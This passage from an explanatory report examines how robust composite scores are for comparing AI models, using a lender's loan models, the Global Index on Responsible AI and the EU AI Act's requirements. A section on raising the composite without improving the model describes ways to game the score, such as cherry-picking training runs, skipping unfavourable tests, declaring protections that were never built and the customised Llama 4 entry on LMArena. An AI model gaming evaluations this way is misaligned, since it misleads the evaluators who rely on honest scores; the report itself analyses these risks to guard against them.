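The test also gets weaker as the number of measures grows. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) ranks 135 countries on 38 indicators of how they govern AI. Leaving out the most influential indicator, the share of low-carbon energy, moved countries by 34 places in total, or about a quarter of a place each on average. Each of the lender's measures carries a quarter of the weight, so leaving one out is a much stricter test.

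### Changing the normalisation and the formula

Statisticians who audited the Global Index recalculated it in 47 ways. They combined seven methods of normalisation with three sets of weights and two kinds of mean, which makes 42 versions, and added five that use only the order of the countries.

Changing the normalisation made little difference with the arithmetic mean. Changing the weights mattered more, and switching to the geometric mean mattered most, especially with equal weights. Many countries have zeros on some indicators, which a geometric mean penalises heavily.

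Even among the versions with linear normalisation, about a third of the countries moved by more than ten places. Countries near the top and bottom moved less than those in the middle. Norway's published range included only first place, while China, ranked 42nd, had a range from 40th to 72nd.

These published ranges are probably too narrow. Adeleke and colleagues based them on 15 versions of the index that all use the arithmetic mean, and removed each country's best and worst result. They did this to stay close to the index's own method, but it leaves out the choice of mean, which the audit had found to matter most. A lender would make the same mistake if it published a range for model A's rank without trying the geometric mean, under which B comes first.

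Another approach is to test the formulas themselves. *When Metrics Disagree* (Gul and Bhat, 2026) compared seven formulas for combining measures of programs that predict missing facts in a database. The tests added noise to the scores, left out each measure and dataset in turn, and removed models one at a time and by family. An average of z-scores, which express each result as a number of standard deviations from the mean, gave the best balance across the tests. Such tests are useful for finding fragile formulas, but, as the last section explained, stability alone is a poor reason to choose one.

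### Changing the noise level and the attack budget

This check comes last because it requires running the tests again. The lender already has resilience scores for A and B at several attack budgets, so it can recompute both means.

| Budget | Arithmetic mean, A | Arithmetic mean, B | Geometric mean, A | Geometric mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.933 | 0.880 | 0.932 | 0.878 |
| 2% | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.864 |
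| 5% | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| 10% | 0.720 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.627 |
| 20% | 0.708 | 0.645 | 0 | 0.334 |

A leads at every budget under the arithmetic mean, but B overtakes it at a budget between 2% and 5% under the geometric mean. A lender that used the arithmetic mean and changed only the budget would conclude that the ranking is stable, so the choices are worth varying together, as the auditors of the Global Index did.

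The lender has tested reliability at only one noise level, so it doesn't yet know whether A would keep its lead at others. If stronger noise lowered A's reliability by 0.02 more than B's, the two arithmetic means would be equal.

A rating based on the lowest score can depend even more on the test conditions. Baweja's study rated seven designs from level 0 to level 4, based on each design's weakest category. The best design was at level 3 under jamming, level 2 under rebroadcast signals and level 0 in normal operation. The other six were at level 0 throughout, so their ratings could not have fallen.

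### Missing scores

That level 0 in normal operation is really a missing score. Nothing had failed, so there was no recovery to measure, and the scoring rule treated missing evidence as the worst possible result.

If a supplier had refused to let the lender attack model A, the model's resilience would be unknown, and its average would depend on how the lender handled the missing score.

| Treatment of the missing resilience score | Model A's average |
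|---|---|
| Average the other three scores | 0.943 |
| Use the mean resilience of B and C (0.55) | 0.845 |
| Count it as 0 | 0.708 |
| Run the test (0.35) | 0.795 |

Averaging a subject's remaining scores is equivalent to filling the gap with their average, as Adeleke and colleagues point out. For A, that means assuming a resilience of 0.943. A supplier can also raise its model's overall score by refusing the test on which the model would do worst.

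Adeleke and colleagues estimate missing values from similar countries instead. When the auditors replaced those estimates with zeros, most countries' ranks hardly changed, but Palestine and Antigua and Barbuda shifted by ten or more places. Their ranks may reflect the estimates more than their policies.

If the lender can't run the missing attack test, it can compute A's average with a resilience of 0 and then of 1. This gives a range from 0.708 to 0.958, which contains the averages of both B and C, so the lender can't say which model is ahead until somebody runs the test.

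### Raising the composite without improving the model

A developer who knows the formula has many ways to gain far more than A's lead of 0.005.

| Change | Gain in model A's average |
|---|---|
| Report equal true positive rates instead of parity as the fairness score | 0.012 |
| Train ten copies and submit the highest scorer | about 0.014 |
| Approve 24 refused applicants from group 2 at random | about 0.015 |
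| Attack with a budget of 2% instead of 5% | 0.100 |
| Leave out resilience and average the rest | 0.148 |

The figure for ten copies assumes they vary as much as A's five runs did. Part of that gain could be real, since some copies may be better than others, and a fresh test set would show how much. Approving applicants at random raises the parity score but makes the model less accurate (see the section on fairness).

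Developers can also raise a score by declaring protective techniques. Three of the seven categories in Baweja's rating depend on which techniques the maker says a receiver has. Baweja constructed a hypothetical simple receiver that claimed all seven techniques. It came second in normal operation with a score of 0.69, while a receiver with a real backup sensor scored 0.34. The simple receiver's errors grew without limit under all four attacks. This example shows that the rating can be gamed, but not that any manufacturer has done so.

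In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its language model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, and it came near the top. This was not the version Meta had released. LMArena then said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to voters.

A composite score can also unintentionally reward bad behaviour. The weakest model in FinTrace, Qwen-3.5-9B, got perfect scores for taking few steps and not repeating itself because it hardly used the tools. Those two scores make up more than half of its total. When Cao and colleagues trained two related models to do the task better, the models chose tools much better, but their efficiency scores fell because they were doing more work.

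The lender can prevent much of this by setting the measures, noise, attack and formula before anyone submits a model, and by running the tests itself on applicants the developers have never seen. It should also ask for the decisions on individual applicants so that it can recompute every score. Gul and Bhat warn that selective reporting is easy when measures disagree, as the lender's four measures do.

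### Setting minimums first

The lender can set a minimum for every measure, as the section on composites did for accuracy, and rank only the models that meet them all. Suppose it requires 0.80 for accuracy, 0.90 for parity, 0.80 for reliability and 0.30 for resilience at a budget of 5%. B fails on parity, so the lender ranks only A and C, and A has the higher average.

If each measure has a minimum, a high score on one can't make up for an unacceptable score on another. Whether a model passes also doesn't depend on the other models in the comparison, so a supplier can't help its own model pass by entering a deliberately bad one.

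The drawback of minimums is that a small difference in one score can rule out a model. A model with a parity score of 0.899 fails even if its other scores are perfect. If the lender had required a resilience of 0.40 instead of 0.30, only C would have passed, so the choice of minimum can determine which model is used. The lender should set each minimum at the score below which it would rather use no model, and leave finer preferences to the ranking.

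Sampling error also affects whether a model meets the minimum. A's parity score of 0.92 is above the minimum of 0.90, but it would fall below that in about 28% of resampled test sets. A stricter rule requires the lower end of the score's confidence interval to be above the minimum. At one-sided 95% confidence, A's lower end is 0.86, which fails, and C's is just over 0.90, which passes. A would need a test set of about 8,000 applicants to pass with the same score. The stricter rule makes sense where wrongly approving a model would do serious harm, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

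The Global Index uses a compromise. Countries whose governments use AI systems with unacceptable risks lose 4% of their total for one system and up to 10% for four or more. A total that is 11% higher before the penalty cancels even the largest deduction, although Adeleke and colleagues say that strong performance elsewhere can't fully offset this misuse. A fifth system adds no further deduction. A minimum would be better for anything the lender regards as unacceptable.

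### Who should set the minimums and weights

Members of the Global Index team set its original weights by dividing 100 points between the parts of the index, based on how relevant each part was and how good its data were. In the 2026 edition, civil society has a weight of only 10%, partly because the data about it vary in quality. Since the weights combine relevance and data quality, a reader can't tell whether a part has a low weight because it matters little or because it is hard to measure.

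For a loan model, the developer should not choose the weights, because any developer can find weights that favour its own model. The lender's fraud department knows most about what successful attacks cost, but a low minimum for fairness harms applicants, who have no say in the lender's decisions. There is a good case for legislators or regulators to set that minimum, or at least for the lender to consult groups that represent applicants. Whoever decides should do so before seeing the results, and the lender should record who decided and why.

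### What official texts require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers accuracy, reliability and resilience to attack, but not fairness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Robustness includes reliability because it concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, and cybersecurity includes resilience because its requirements mention inputs designed to cause mistakes. The company that provides the system must declare its accuracy, and the measures used, in the instructions for use.

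The article sets no numerical minimums and doesn't require a composite score. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Act turns some of its ethical principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems. The Act leaves the provider to decide what level is appropriate for a loan model.

The Act addresses fairness separately, in its rules on data, which require providers to look for bias. This can be difficult for a lender that holds no data on ethnicity. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, that lets providers process such sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, won't suffice, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards.

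The same law postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. A privately used loan model already in service by 2 December 2027 is covered only if its design changes significantly after that date.

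Late technical standards were one reason for the change, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Standards matter because a provider that follows one can be legally presumed to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies once the Commission has reviewed the standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

| European standard | Subject | Status |
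|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published July 2026, applicable since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development as of July 2026 |
| EN 18229, part 4 | Accuracy | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| EN 18229, part 5 | Robustness | Project began 4 August 2026 |

The lender has no finished European standard under the Act for any of its four scores. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the quality management standard the first to support the Act, and Digital Policy Alert gives the date from which the standard applies. It covers how a provider organises its work, not how a model scores. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page gives the dates for the cybersecurity standard, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) gives the status of the bias standard. The accuracy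 project appears in the *AI trustworthiness framework* listing from DIN, Germany's standards body, which lists the robustness project with the same starting date.

Some high-risk systems won't need a resilience score to comply with Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Under the amending law, a high-risk system counts as compliant if it meets certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements.

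In the United States, NIST's risk framework is voluntary. It recommends that organisations measure the characteristics of trustworthy AI and weigh the trade-offs between them in context, but it doesn't prescribe how much risk to accept or how to combine the measurements. So neither Article 15 nor the NIST framework requires a composite score. The unfinished European standards could still specify measures or minimums.

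### A one-page report on model A

The lender can put the results on one page. The form below uses the figures for model A, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Item | Entry for model A |
|---|---|
| Use | Approving or refusing personal loans |
| Test set | 1,000 applicants with known outcomes: 700 in group 1, 300 in group 2 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 (0.925–0.955); group 1 0.957, group 2 0.900 |
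| Parity | 0.92 (0.85–0.99); group 2 has the lower approval rate |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | Group 1 4.7%, group 2 8.0% |
| Uncreditworthy applicants approved | Group 1 3.7%, group 2 12.0% |
| Reliability | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) at one noise level, 20 copies per applicant |
| Errors under that noise | 8.4% of decisions |
| Resilience | 0.35 (0.32–0.38) at a 5% budget; 0.90 at 1%, 0.75 at 2%, 0.05 at 10% |
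| Attacker | Full knowledge of the model; may change any numerical field; a stronger attack could lower the score |
| Robust accuracy | 0.329 at a 5% budget |
| Minimums | Passes all four as measured; parity fails if the lower confidence limit must reach 0.90 |
| Composite | 0.795 (0.776–0.814), arithmetic mean, equal weights, no further normalisation |
| Resampling | First of three models in about 59% of test sets, if the models' errors are unrelated |
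| Retraining | Mean composite over five seeds 0.790, against 0.791 for B |
| Weights | First under 49.8% of all weightings |
| One measure left out | First in one case of four |
| Formula | First on the arithmetic and quadratic means; B first on the geometric mean, TOPSIS and the minimum |
| Missing | Reliability at other noise levels; attacks limited to fields that applicants can falsify; privacy |
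| Weights and minimums set by | The lender; applicants not consulted |
| Finding | More accurate than B and C; overall order of A and B not settled |
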